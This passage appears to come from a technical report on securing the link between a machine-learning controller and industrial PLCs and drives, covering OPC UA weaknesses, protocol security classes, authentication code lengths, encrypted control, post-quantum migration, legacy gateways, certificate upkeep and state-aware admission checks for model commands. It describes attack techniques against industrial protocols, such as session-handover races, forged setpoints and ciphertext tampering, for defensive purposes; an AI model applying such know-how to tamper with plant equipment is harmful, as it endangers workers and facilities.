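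That last point is weaker for a machine-learning controller. An eavesdropper can learn from such values how the plant responds and then hide a manipulation better, as Mattos and colleagues and Rani and Franceschetti point out. Authentication would stop such an attacker from altering the messages, so it is still the priority. Encryption adds protection in case the attacker later steals a signing key or tampers with a sensor.

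### What formal analysis found in OPC UA

*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA* (Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer, 2025) condenses 528 pages of the OPC UA standard into a mathematical model for ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks by someone who can read, block, change and invent any network message. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable, so it finds flaws in how the messages fit together.

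The researchers found eight new weaknesses in version 1.05 of OPC UA, six of which also affect version 1.04. They conclude that the protocol meets all its goals if no key has leaked, except for a race condition when one user hands an open session to another. An attacker can hold back a request from the first user until after the handover, and the PLC then treats it as coming from the second. If an engineer took over the model's session to change the speed limits, a delayed command from the model could run with the engineer's rights. The safest option is to give the model a session that nobody else uses.

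Most of the other attacks start with a stolen key, and one of them affects the choice between modes. Every request in an OPC UA session carries a secret token, which anyone on the network can read if messages are signed but not encrypted. An attacker who also has the private key of the model's computer can renew the channel, obtain new message keys and continue the logged-in user's session without needing that user's password or smart card. In response, the OPC Foundation decided to disable the signing-only mode by default, though its October 2025 text still describes the mode as sufficient where secrecy is not required.

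The standard let software send passwords without separate encryption when the channel itself was encrypted, on the reasoning that the channel already hid them. If the channel's keys leaked, the password leaked too, whereas signing-only connections had to encrypt the password separately. The OPC Foundation now recommends encrypting passwords separately in every mode.

Two further weaknesses involve devices that accept any certificate from a client, where switching off this check undermines others. In the first, an attacker can make the device sign data of the attacker's choosing and, with elliptic curves, use the result to impersonate it completely. In the second, an attacker can make a PLC misidentify the computer that sent a request, because the elliptic-curve version, unlike the older RSA version, omitted the intended recipient's identity from a reply.

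Later versions of the standard include most of the fixes that Diemunsch and colleagues proposed, but leave out some that would have made new products incompatible with old ones, so part of the risk remains. The researchers' proofs cover every option but not every combination of options. The proofs also apply only to the written standard, so they don't rule out programming errors in a product.

### How plants configure it

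In practice, many devices offer no protection. Pinto reports in *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* that the security company Bitsight found 14,220 OPC UA devices on the internet between June 2024 and June 2025. More than half, 7,358, let anyone connect without identifying themselves. Of the 11,206 that listed their security modes, 80% offered a mode with no security, and 29% offered only that mode.

A device that offers the insecure mode may not use it, so the 80% does not measure how much traffic is unprotected. The 29% is stronger evidence of weak security, because those devices can't communicate more securely until someone reconfigures them. Pinto also notes that some devices may be decoys set up by researchers. About 800 ran two open-source programs that researchers often use for that purpose. Only 5% of the devices that allowed anonymous access reported that their audit log was on, so few of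 their owners would have a record of an intrusion.

*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), an earlier internet-wide scan, found problematic settings on 92% of the deployments it reached. Several hundred devices shared a single certificate, a weakness similar to the Siemens PLCs' shared key pair. Suppliers are partly to blame. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (2021) found that many software libraries and products did not support some of the protocol's security features, so engineers could not turn them on.

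Both scans cover only internet-facing devices, whose owners have already ignored the usual advice against exposing them. Devices deep inside a plant may be better configured, or worse because their owners rely on the firewall. Either way, specifying "OPC UA" in a purchase order does not by itself secure the model's link. The order should also specify the security mode, the certificate checks and the logging, and someone should test them after installation.

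### How the other industrial protocols compare

Modbus has had a secure version since 2018. The Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security* explains that it wraps each ordinary Modbus message in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and that both ends present certificates. The certificate can also state the sender's role, such as operator, an example from *Evolving towards secure Modbus* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A plant could give the model a role that permits writing only the speed setpoint, and an intruder on the model's server could not change that role without invalidating the certificate.

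Few plants use this version, according to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026), partly because control equipment lasts so long. The version also covers only Modbus over ordinary networks. Many devices still use Modbus over serial cables, which can run for more than a kilometre. No standard protection for those cables exists, so Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a design in *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide*.

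CIP Security protects EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in plants with Rockwell PLCs. It uses TLS, and a variant of TLS for fast traffic. Devices authenticate each other with either certificates or keys that an engineer installs in advance. The engineer can choose integrity protection with or without encryption.

Electricity and water utilities use DNP3, which has a Secure Authentication extension. When a device using the extension receives a critical command, such as an order to open a circuit breaker, it replies with a random challenge. The sender must return a MAC over the challenge and the command. An attacker can't reuse a recorded reply because the next challenge will differ. The exchange takes extra messages, although a faster mode lets the sender attach the MAC to the command itself. In 2017 Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner formally analysed version 5 of the extension and found that its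 core design met its goals.

PROFINET, which links the PLC and the drive on the motor bench, has three security classes. Class 1 hardens devices, for example by having manufacturers sign the files that describe them, but leaves the live messages unprotected. Class 2 authenticates the live messages, and class 3 also encrypts them. Class 2 on both devices would have stopped the attack by Mattos and colleagues, because their computer on the cable could not have produced valid authentication codes for the false setpoints or speed readings. Class 3 would also have prevented the researchers from learning the motor's response by reading intercepted messages.

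| Protocol | What it authenticates | What it encrypts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus over TLS | Both ends and every message | Contents, under the usual TLS settings | Serial cables; what each role may write |
| CIP Security | Both ends and the protected messages | Contents, if the engineer chooses | Any traffic that the engineer leaves unprotected |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Critical commands | Nothing | Secrecy; readings, unless the device also demands proof for them |
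| PROFINET class 1 | Device description files | Nothing | All live messages |
| PROFINET class 2 | Both ends and live messages | No cyclic process data | Eavesdropping on setpoints and readings |
| PROFINET class 3 | Both ends and live messages | Cyclic process data as well | Delay, blocking and stolen keys, as with all the others |

CISA points out that plants often leave the secure versions of protocols turned off to make equipment easier to connect. Where a device has no secure version, the guide recommends a gateway that wraps the old protocol in TLS. The cable from the gateway to the device remains unprotected. The next section covers the time and money such retrofits require.

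### Computing on encrypted measurements

An ordinary secure channel ends at the model's computer, which has to decrypt the measurements to use them. If a cloud company owns that computer, the company can read everything sent over the channel. Encrypted control addresses this by letting the remote computer calculate a command without decrypting the measurements. Kogiso and Fujita proposed an early version in 2015.

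A small calculation shows the principle. It uses Paillier encryption, a method from 1999, with absurdly small numbers. The plant picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, 35. To encrypt a number $m$, it picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$c = (1 + 35m)\, r^{35} \bmod 1225$$

where 1,225 is 35 squared and "mod" means the remainder after division. Suppose the pressure is 4 hundredths of a bar too low, and the remote controller should raise the motor's speed by 3 RPM for each hundredth. With $m = 4$ and $r = 2$, the plant gets $c = 88$ and sends it. The controller cubes this number and takes the remainder, which gives 372.

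The plant then decrypts 372 by raising it to the 12th power, taking the remainder (141), subtracting 1, dividing by 35 and multiplying by 3. The exponent 12 and the final multiplier 3 are both computed from the secret primes. The result is 12, which is 3 times 4, so the motor speeds up by 12 RPM. Cubing the encrypted number multiplied the hidden number by 3, and multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the hidden ones. The controller can therefore compute any weighted sum of readings with whole-number weights.

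With primes of realistic size, the cloud company learns neither the pressure nor the command. It knows the multiplier, at least in this version, and can see when messages arrive. Encryption also expands a 2-byte reading to 512 bytes when the product of the primes is 2,048 bits long.

This kind of encryption doesn't show that the answer is right, and it makes tampering easier. Someone on the path who squares 372 and divides by 1,225 gets a remainder of 1,184. When the plant decrypts this, the speed change has doubled from 12 to 24, and the attacker didn't need to know either number. A MAC on the message would stop this, but it wouldn't protect against a malicious or faulty remote computer, which could attach a valid MAC to any number. To guard against that, the plant would have to check the answer against its own limits, repeat some of the calculations, or require a cryptographic proof that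 the computer followed the agreed program. Such proofs exist, but they take much more computation than the program itself, and they would still pass if the model were bad.

Neural networks are harder to run on encrypted data. Each layer computes weighted sums, which Paillier encryption can handle, and then usually applies a step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The remote computer can't do that step because it can't tell which encrypted numbers are negative. It can send the sums back to the plant after every layer, but this adds a round trip each time and leaves the plant to do part of the computation. Or it can use fully homomorphic encryption, which also allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied together, and replace the step with a polynomial approximation. The approximation is accurate only within a certain range, so unusual readings could produce a badly wrong command.

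Computing on encrypted data has become much faster. In 2016 Microsoft's CryptoNets took about 250 seconds to recognise a batch of encrypted handwritten digits, and by 2019 a successor took about two seconds for one digit. A similarly small network might keep up with a setpoint every 10 seconds, but not with the 2-millisecond cycle between PLC and drive. For most plants it is simpler to run the model on their own computer. Encrypted control makes sense mainly where the owner has to use someone else's computer and regards the readings as a trade secret.

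### Algorithms in equipment that lasts decades

Controllers commonly stay in service for 15 to 25 years, according to Vardhan and colleagues. A PLC installed in 2026 may still be running in 2051, when some of its cryptography will probably be obsolete. In Bitsight's scan, 74% of the devices that listed their security policies already offered only outdated or insecure ones. The OPC Foundation notes that 2,048-bit RSA keys can already count as insecure and that products should accept keys of up to 4,096 bits, so that owners can switch to longer keys without new equipment.

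A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, even with longer keys. MACs and symmetric encryption with long keys would remain secure. In the motor example, the MAC on each command would still protect it, but an attacker could forge the certificates that the two machines use to open their channel. Forged signatures on PLC software would be worse, because they could give the attacker control of the PLC.

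An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a computer that can break the encryption exists. Old motor speeds will hardly matter by then, but a secret recipe might. The urgent concern for control is that someone may be able to forge signatures before a plant can replace the signature method in its devices.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Its draft transition plan of November 2024 would discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and rule out all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures and key agreement after 2035. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations should work out by 2028 what they need to change, finish the most important changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. CISA warned in 2024 that operational technology would probably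 be among the last areas to move to post-quantum cryptography, because its equipment is replaced slowly and updates need extensive testing.

A plant should treat 2035 as the latest acceptable date, because advances in breaking the old methods could bring it forward. The PLC installed in 2026 would be nine years old by then, with up to 16 years of service left.

Size is also an obstacle. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. In OPC UA, a certificate and anything attached to it must fit into a single piece of a message, and the OPC Foundation lets devices that use elliptic curves have buffers as small as 1,024 bytes, which is too small for even the signature. A buffer of 8,192 bytes, the minimum for RSA, would hold one certificate with its 1,312-byte public key and 2,420-byte signature, plus the signature on the opening request.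 Adding an intermediate authority's certificate would bring the total to more than 9,000 bytes.

Buyers can prepare for this before the protocols change by asking for spare memory and processing power, and for a PLC that accepts new algorithms through a signed update. The update mechanism should use a post-quantum signature from the start, because once attackers can forge the older signatures, owners will have no safe way to install the new ones.

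## Can real-time loops and old controllers carry this protection?

A MAC takes time to compute and adds bytes to the message. Neither matters much between the model's server and the PLC in the motor example, because the server sends a command only every 10 seconds. A check that took 50 milliseconds would use half a percent of that interval. The server could sign and encrypt every command, and could usually rebuild a broken connection before the next command was due.

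The link between the PLC and the drive leaves far less time for security checks. Each device sends a message every 2 milliseconds, so it has to compute one code and check another in every cycle. On the test bench of Mattos and colleagues, the limit for a connection fault was three delayed cycles in a row (6 milliseconds), so a security check that occasionally caused a delay that long could stop the motor without any attacker.

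### How long must the code be?

HMAC-SHA256 produces a 32-byte code. The PLC on the bench sends only 4 bytes of process data per message, and the drive's replies carry the same amount, so the code would be eight times as long as the data it protects.

Ethernet is fast enough to carry the 32-byte code. At 100 megabits per second, the usual speed for PROFINET, sending it takes less than 3 microseconds. An Ethernet message must contain at least 46 bytes of data, so one with 4 bytes of process data is already mostly padding. On a serial cable at 19,200 bits per second, a common speed for Modbus, sending the code takes about 18 milliseconds, or nine of the motor's cycles.

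On slow links, engineers may therefore send only the first few bytes of the code. A 4-byte code has $2^{32}$ possible values, about 4.3 billion. An attacker without the key can only guess, and one guess in every 2-millisecond cycle would succeed on average after

$$\frac{2^{32}}{500\ \text{guesses per second}} \approx 8.6\ \text{million seconds} \approx 99\ \text{days}$$

These attempts would be easy to notice because the drive would reject about 43 million messages a day. If the guesses replaced genuine messages, the third wrong one in a row would cause a connection fault. If the attacker inserted them between genuine messages, the motor would keep running, but a successful guess would change the setpoint for only 2 milliseconds and the speed by less than 1 RPM. A forged control word could have a greater effect, since a drive that has received a stop order may not restart by itself.

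The average wait of 99 days also depends on the drive checking no more than 500 guesses a second. Ethernet at 100 megabits a second can deliver almost 150,000 short messages a second, and if the drive checked them all, the average wait would fall to about eight hours. A plant that uses short codes should limit the number of attempts and raise an alarm long before a guess is likely to succeed.

Short codes also become riskier as the number of devices grows. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with which PLCs regularly report what software they are running. Das and colleagues calculate that 10,000 PLCs reporting once a second for 20 years would produce 6.3 trillion codes. If an attacker sent as many forgeries, about 1,500 would get through with 4-byte codes. The chance of even one getting through would be about 1 in 3 million with 8-byte codes and practically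 zero with 16-byte codes. Das and colleagues recommend 16 bytes, and on Ethernet there is little reason to use fewer.

### Spreading a code over several messages

Some links have no room for a 16-byte authentication code. *Take a Bite of the Reality Sandwich* (2021) gives the example of a moving machine whose sensors report to its controller over a crowded radio channel. The controller can tolerate one faulty reading, but several malicious ones can eventually damage the equipment or endanger people. Shortening the code makes malicious readings harder to detect reliably. A single long code for a batch of readings would be stronger, but the controller would have to act on several readings before it could check any of them.

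*Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020) proposes a compromise that spreads each message's authentication code over several messages. For example, the sender can compute a 16-byte code for each message and cut it into four pieces. Each message then carries only 4 bytes, which combine one piece of its own code with one piece from the code of each of the previous three messages. The receiver can make a weak check of a message at once, and it has checked all 16 bytes of that message's code after three more messages arrive.

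For the motor, those three messages take 6 milliseconds, during which a forged setpoint could change the speed by about 2 RPM. That is tolerable if the drive then rejects the forgery and returns to the last fully checked setpoint. The same delay would be less acceptable for an order to open a circuit breaker, because the breaker may have moved before the check is complete. If the messages carrying the remaining pieces are lost or an attacker blocks them, the receiver can never finish checking the earlier message, so it must limit how many partly checked messages it will act on.

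### Measured delays

Recent measurements suggest that computing a MAC is rarely the main problem. Das and colleagues added one MAC per cycle to OpenPLC, an open-source PLC program, running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer. In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025), Herath, Liu and colleagues tested MACs on GOOSE messages, which electrical substations use to report faults and open circuit breakers. The most urgent of these messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

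Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured a longer chain. A sensor sent its readings over IO-Link Wireless, a short-range industrial radio system, to a gateway, which passed them to a PLC over OPC UA. In every test except a baseline, the readings travelled inside a safety protocol, which detects lost or repeated messages but has no secret key. The researchers recorded 10,000 cycles for each combination of network and security settings and reported averages rather than medians.

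| Test | Typical time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues: OpenPLC on a Raspberry Pi 5, one MAC per 10 ms cycle | Median execution rose from 0.00013 to 0.0054 ms | 0.317 ms to respond |
| Herath and colleagues: simulated substation device on a computer, GOOSE with a MAC | Average 0.38 ms | 0.64 ms |
| Beuster and colleagues: IO-Link Wireless, 5 ms cycle, without and with a 4-byte MAC | Average 1.50 and 1.86 ms | 2.70 and 2.90 ms |
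| Beuster and colleagues: OPC UA over Ethernet, without and with signing and encryption | Average 4.29 and 4.12 ms | 8.27 and 9.80 ms |
| Beuster and colleagues: the same over Wi-Fi 6 | Average 5.47 and 5.45 ms | 85.85 and 76.81 ms |
| Beuster and colleagues: the same over a private 5G network | Average 27.02 and 30.88 ms | 52.37 and 59.44 ms |

Signing and encryption barely changed OPC UA's average times on Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and the small fall on Ethernet is well within normal variation. The safety protocol added much more time because it sends a request and waits for a reply. Even without any cryptography, it raised the Ethernet average from 1.78 to 4.29 milliseconds.

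PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the organisation that maintains PROFINET, says in *profinet security* that encryption takes a great deal of computing time and that many applications don't need it. Beuster and colleagues' results don't support the first point for their equipment, but encryption may be harder to run on the small processors in older drives and sensors.

Longer messages had a clearer effect, reducing the number of devices each radio track could serve. At a 5-millisecond cycle, one track could serve eight devices without the safety protocol, four with it, and two once each message also carried a 4-byte MAC. A plant that adds authentication to a full wireless network may therefore need more radio equipment or a slower cycle, even if every processor is fast enough.

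Beuster and colleagues prefer 5G to Wi-Fi for safety messages, although 5G is slower on average. With a time limit of 65 milliseconds, no 5G message in their tests would have been late, while Wi-Fi would have exceeded the limit at least once in every configuration. The difference matters for an emergency stop but hardly for a model that writes every 10 seconds. At one reading every 50 milliseconds, the tests' 10,000 cycles last only about eight minutes, so they provide little evidence about delays that occur once a week.

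OPC UA in this form would be too slow for the motor's fast link, even without security. The slowest unprotected message over Ethernet took 6.47 milliseconds, more than three of the motor's cycles. That link needs a protocol with built-in real-time security, such as PROFINET with security class 2.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *profinet specification* lists an update that extends secure communication to PROFINET's class 3 real-time traffic, but products appear later than specifications. Computer & Automation reports that devices with security class 1 are already in use, but these do not authenticate live messages. There seem to be no published timings for a commercial PLC and drive that authenticate every message in a 2-millisecond cycle.

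The Raspberry Pi result is encouraging but doesn't show how long the codes would take on old PLCs, many of which have much slower processors. On a controller 100 times slower, each code would take about half a millisecond. Computing one and checking another would then use half of the motor's cycle, before the PLC had run any of its control program. A buyer should ask the manufacturer for the worst-case time at the shortest cycle, with every security option switched on.

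An attacker can also overload a device by flooding it with messages to check. In tests by Herath and colleagues, the receiver rejected 1,000 forged messages a second without congestion. The MAC alone did not stop replays, but adding a sequence-number check did. Neither measure could recover messages that an attacker had dropped.

### Signing in batches

Digital signatures take much more computation than MACs, especially signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Das and colleagues cite earlier measurements on OpenPLC in which hash-based signing took 88% to 99% of the time needed for each software report. Some of these signature methods require the signer to save a record before releasing each signature, so that it never uses the same one-time key twice. Saving these records limited the test system to 217 signatures a second.

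The same limit would affect message counters. If the drive saved its latest counter to permanent memory after every message from the PLC, it would write 500 times a second, so agreeing on a new key for each connection is more practical.

Das and colleagues attach a MAC to each report and sign only a summary of many reports. This cut the work of the computer that collects the reports by a factor of 90 compared with signing each one using the post-quantum method ML-DSA, and by a factor of 878 when the computer also had to save its records permanently.

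A signed summary still doesn't prove which machine wrote a report, because the collecting computer has the MAC keys and could have forged it. Each PLC therefore adds a second code, made with a key that only it knows, and reveals that key once the signed summary has fixed the report's contents. An outsider can then check the report's origin, and an attacker who learns the key does so too late to change the report. A plant could use the same method for a log of motor commands, with one signature a minute instead of 30,000.

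### Gateways for old equipment

In interviews for guidance that CISA published in February 2026, some owners said that upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the original, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Some also had to pay extra licence fees. Owners can avoid the expense of replacing an old PLC by adding a gateway, which communicates securely with the model's server, checks each command and passes it to the PLC in the old protocol.

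*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* describes a gateway program of this kind called SigmaServer, which presents old devices to the rest of the plant through secure OPC UA. The researchers tested it in a laboratory plant with simulated moulding machines and robot arms, where one of the old devices was a Raspberry Pi imitating a Modbus temperature controller. Messages took less than 2.6 milliseconds end to end. SigmaServer's own processing averaged 21 microseconds, not counting cryptography, and it needed at most 19 mebibytes of memory, so it could run on modest hardware.

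A delay of 2.6 milliseconds is negligible for a setpoint sent every 10 seconds. Between the PLC and the drive, it would exceed a whole cycle, and a gateway at each end of the cable might double it. A general-purpose gateway therefore belongs in front of the PLC, while the faster link from the PLC to the drive needs either devices with built-in security or physical protection.

The gateway does not protect the old cable between it and the PLC. An attacker connected to that cable can still forge, alter, replay, delay or drop commands. The gateway's log could then show the model's genuine command for 1,540 RPM when the PLC had received 1,640. Readings sent back over the cable are also exposed. If the attacker changes a pressure reading before it reaches the gateway, the gateway adds a valid code to the false value, which makes it look more trustworthy.

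FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI, which maintain many of the main industrial protocols, accept this limit in *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026). They advise owners to isolate old devices on as small a network as possible, because larger networks are harder to guard, and to restrict physical access to it. They suggest treating Ethernet protocols without security like older fieldbuses, which have no authentication.

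For the motor, the gateway would best go in the same locked cabinet as the PLC, with a short cable between them. Putting it in a control room 200 metres away would leave that much cable to protect. CISA also suggests watching for devices that send messages too often, which can reveal forgeries where the protocol has no authentication. If the gateway writes one setpoint every 10 seconds and a monitor on the cable counts two in that time, somebody else is also sending setpoints. Counting messages would not reveal an attacker who alters the genuine one, but reading the setpoint back from the PLC by another route might.

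A failed gateway cuts the model off from the PLC. If the gateway restarts within a minute, the motor misses about six commands and usually holds its last setpoint. A bypass that connects the model directly to the PLC when the gateway fails would let an attacker remove the protection by crashing the gateway. It is safer to block the model's commands and leave local control running, or to install a standby gateway with its own key.

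Planned interruptions need the same preparation. CISA recommends updating devices at the edge of the plant network more often than other equipment. A gateway there may need several restarts a year, while the PLC behind it runs without restarting.

CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) proposes shrinking the unprotected part gradually. When an old device fails, the owner buys a replacement that communicates securely by default and contains a small gateway for the remaining old devices. The replacement uses the old protocol only when necessary. The owner should specify in advance which devices may use the old protocol, since an attacker could otherwise pretend to be an old device and avoid the security checks.

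### Keeping certificates up to date

Before the model's server can trust a new PLC, somebody has to enrol it. The PLC generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the plant's certificate authority a request to sign a certificate for the public key. The authority must verify that the request comes from the new PLC. The simplest method is for a technician to connect the PLC directly to an enrolment computer on a workbench before it joins the plant network.

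Renewing certificates takes more work over the years. In a plant with 70 certificates that each last one year, one expires about every five days. Help Net Security reports that responsibility for renewal is often unclear, because operators look after the devices and security staff look after the certificates. Most of the owners CISA interviewed found certificates difficult to set up and maintain, and some feared that an expired certificate would make a device discard a critical safety message.

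It is reasonable to fear that an expired certificate will stop a motor. Expiry doesn't physically affect the motor, and the private key is no more likely to be in the wrong hands than it was a minute earlier. Stopping the motor could do more harm than an attack that probably isn't happening. CISA therefore advises buyers to choose products that "fail loudly" when a certificate expires but let critical processes continue. According to *Towards ISA/IEC 62443-conform Public Key Infrastructures*, the industrial security standard IEC 62443 similarly requires that the failure of a certificate service not interrupt or significantly delay a control system's essential functions.

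When a certificate expires, the PLC can continue safely if it ignores only the expiry date and still checks signatures. The check still works, so the PLC can keep rejecting forged commands while it raises an alarm on every shift until somebody renews the certificate. The remaining risk is that an attacker has stolen the old key. If the plant has revoked a certificate, for example after a break-in, the PLC should stop accepting it immediately.

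CISA also mentions opportunistic TLS as a temporary solution, in which an expired certificate creates a log entry but does not block communication. If the secure connection fails, the link can fall back to no protection, and an attacker on the path may be able to cause that failure. Opportunistic TLS protects against eavesdroppers better than an unprotected protocol does, but it may not stop someone who wants to change the motor's speed.

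An expired certificate can also cause trouble long after its expiry date. A PLC that checks certificates only when a connection opens may run for weeks with an expired one. If a brief power cut then makes every device reconnect at once, the connections that rely on expired certificates fail. Automatic renewal well before the expiry date prevents most of these failures, provided that someone receives an alarm when a renewal fails.

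### Wrong clocks and failed devices

A PLC with the wrong time can reject a valid certificate. If its battery dies and its clock goes back to the year 2000, every certificate appears not to be valid yet. The PLC may then refuse to connect even to the server that could correct its clock. To avoid this, it can save the time regularly and never restart from a time earlier than the last one saved, or accept the time from a local source that needs no certificate. An attacker might falsify that source, so the PLC should accept only small corrections automatically and leave larger ones to a person.

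If commands carry an expiry time, a small clock error can cause the PLC to reject them. Suppose each command to the motor is valid for 10 seconds and the PLC's clock runs 12 seconds fast. Every command arrives already expired, and the model loses control even though all the keys and certificates are valid. The time limit has to allow for the largest expected clock error plus the normal delay.

A hardware failure is harder to handle. Suppose the PLC breaks at night, and the technician on duty has a spare and a backup of the program. The private key is locked inside the broken PLC by design, so the spare has a different identity, which the model's server doesn't recognise. If the drive also requires authentication, it rejects the spare too, and the motor can't run until someone enrols the spare.

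CISA's April 2026 guide recommends keeping up-to-date standby equipment that staff can install quickly, with the necessary engineering software and licences on site. For an authenticated link, the standby PLC also needs its own valid certificate, which must already be on the server's and drive's trust lists. Staff need to renew that certificate while the PLC is in storage, because a spare stored for three years may otherwise have an expired certificate and be unable to connect.

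If no spare PLC is enrolled, the technician needs a way to approve one without a security specialist. For example, turning a key switch on the drive could let it accept one new PLC over a direct cable, with a certificate that lasts until the next working day. The system should log this and alert the security team. Emergency operator accounts aren't enough, because they identify a person rather than the new device. The technician can also leave the model disconnected overnight, since restoring local control of the motor is more urgent.

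In the morning, the security team should revoke the broken PLC's certificate. Otherwise, if the device goes to a repair shop with its private key still inside and someone there gets it running again, the plant's other machines would still accept it.

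## How can a plant tell whether an authentic command is safe?

A valid signature shows which server sent a command for 1,600 RPM, but the signature is just as valid if an intruder on that server wrote the command or the model made a mistake. *A digital twin internal to a PLC to detect malicious commands* (Werth and Morris, 2023) reports a test of such an attack on a simulated pipeline. Malware on an operator's workstation, which the PLC trusted, switched the pump to manual mode and ran it at full power. The message looked normal in a recording of the network traffic, but the pressure rose past its safe limit. Authentication and encryption would not have stopped the attack, because the workstation was allowed to send commands.

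Stopping such a command takes an admission check, which tests whether an authentic command may go ahead in the plant's present state.

### One motor command, checked step by step

Suppose the motor is running at 1,560 RPM and the model sends a command to raise it to 1,600. After verifying the command's authentication code and counter, the gateway in front of the PLC reads the current setpoint and the state of the guard switch from the PLC and applies the engineers' rules. These are the motor's earlier rules plus a limit on total change and a waiting time after human action.

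| Check | Rule | This command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | The model may write only the speed setpoint | Speed setpoint | Pass |
| Range | 1,200 to 1,650 RPM | 1,600 RPM | Pass |
| Step size | At most 50 RPM from the setpoint now in the PLC | 40 RPM | Pass |
| Rate of change | At least 10 seconds between commands; at most 100 RPM of net change in 10 minutes | 10 seconds; 90 RPM, counting earlier steps | Pass |
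| Recent human action | No write by an operator in the last 15 minutes | Last write 22 minutes ago | Pass |
| Guard | Closed | Closed | Pass |

The gateway writes 1,600 to the tag, reads the tag back, and logs the command with the readings it relied on. If the tag still holds 1,560, either the write failed or another sender has overwritten the new value, and the gateway raises an alarm. The measured speed is needed to tell whether the motor followed the command, because a correct value in the tag shows only that the PLC stored the number.

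If an operator had slowed the motor three minutes earlier, the gateway would have refused the same command. The operator may have heard a noise that no sensor picks up, and the model should not undo that decision ten seconds later.

The plant can also change between the gateway's check and the write. A technician might open the guard a tenth of a second after the gateway reads the switch. The PLC's interlock detects this because it tests the guard in every cycle, so the plant needs both the interlock and the gateway's check.

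None of these rules covers the bearing. If it is overheating, the gateway will still approve 1,600 RPM until an engineer adds a rule about bearing temperature and supplies the gateway with that reading.

### Why the command alone cannot settle the answer

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) studied operators who type commands to a PLC in ordinary language. One of their examples is "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects a person reaching in. The same command is acceptable when the beams are clear and dangerous when something interrupts them.

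It follows that no checker can get both cases right from the words alone. Suppose that the correct answer to command $c$ is "allow" in one state and "deny" in the other. A checker that receives only $c$ has the same input both times. If it follows fixed rules, it gives the same answer both times and is wrong once. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability $q$, the number of correct answers to expect over the two cases is

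$$q + (1-q) = 1$$

so guessing does no better on average than always giving the same answer. A larger model or a better prompt makes no difference. Adding the plant's rules doesn't help either, since the rules are also the same in both cases. The argument applies equally to a numerical setpoint. A range check that reads only the message cannot distinguish 1,600 RPM with a cool bearing from 1,600 RPM with a hot one.

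Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of test cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states, and the command was acceptable in only one of them. In 12 pairs, the states differed in a single value. For instance, "Switch the heater on" was acceptable with the tank at 40 °C and unacceptable at 92 °C. Four openly available language models judged each case from the command alone, then with the rules, and then with the rules and the machine's state. A pair counted as correct only if the model judged both cases correctly.

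| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without state were luck, because the models gave different answers to identical questions and the majority happened to be correct.

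Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Of the 50 cases, 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every case and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34%. Neither could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and their ranking would have reversed if most of the cases had been safe. Taukoor and colleagues therefore propose an "answerability audit" before models are compared, which records what information the correct answer depends on and checks that the model receives it.

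Models given the state did not necessarily use it. Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94% of the cases. When the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, so its score depended on the state values.

Some dangerous commands can be recognised without checking the plant's state. Mistral 7B denied 32 of 35 out-of-range commands when it was given the permitted ranges, and eight when it was not. Filters that screen text for harmful content were a poor substitute for checking the plant's state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

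The tests' limits don't affect the proof, but they make the scores a poor guide to how often models would fail in a plant. The researchers wrote the commands and chose the states. They also made up the rules for two of the three systems, and took the filling station's rules from a real PLC program. Every state reading was complete, current and clearly labelled, and no command reached real or simulated equipment. The four models are also small by current standards, and stronger ones would probably score higher when given the state.

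A short program that applied the rules directly got all 50 cases right, as it had to, because the same rules defined the correct answers. The result still suggests using a language model to translate a request into a proposed setpoint, and ordinary software to check that setpoint against readings taken from the plant instead of the requester's description of them.

### Grading a proposed action

A check may need to consider procedures and faulty instruments as well as the plant's state. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing language models that advise operators during faults. It scores the diagnosis separately from the proposed action, because a model may diagnose a cooling failure correctly and still recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a broken flow meter.

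Each proposal must pass five checks. Its record must be complete, its evidence must be valid, and its account of the hazard must be good enough to justify the action. The action must be within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and its predicted physical consequences must be acceptable. The plant's profile, rather than the model, sets how far ahead the prediction runs, because a shorter period could leave out delayed harm.

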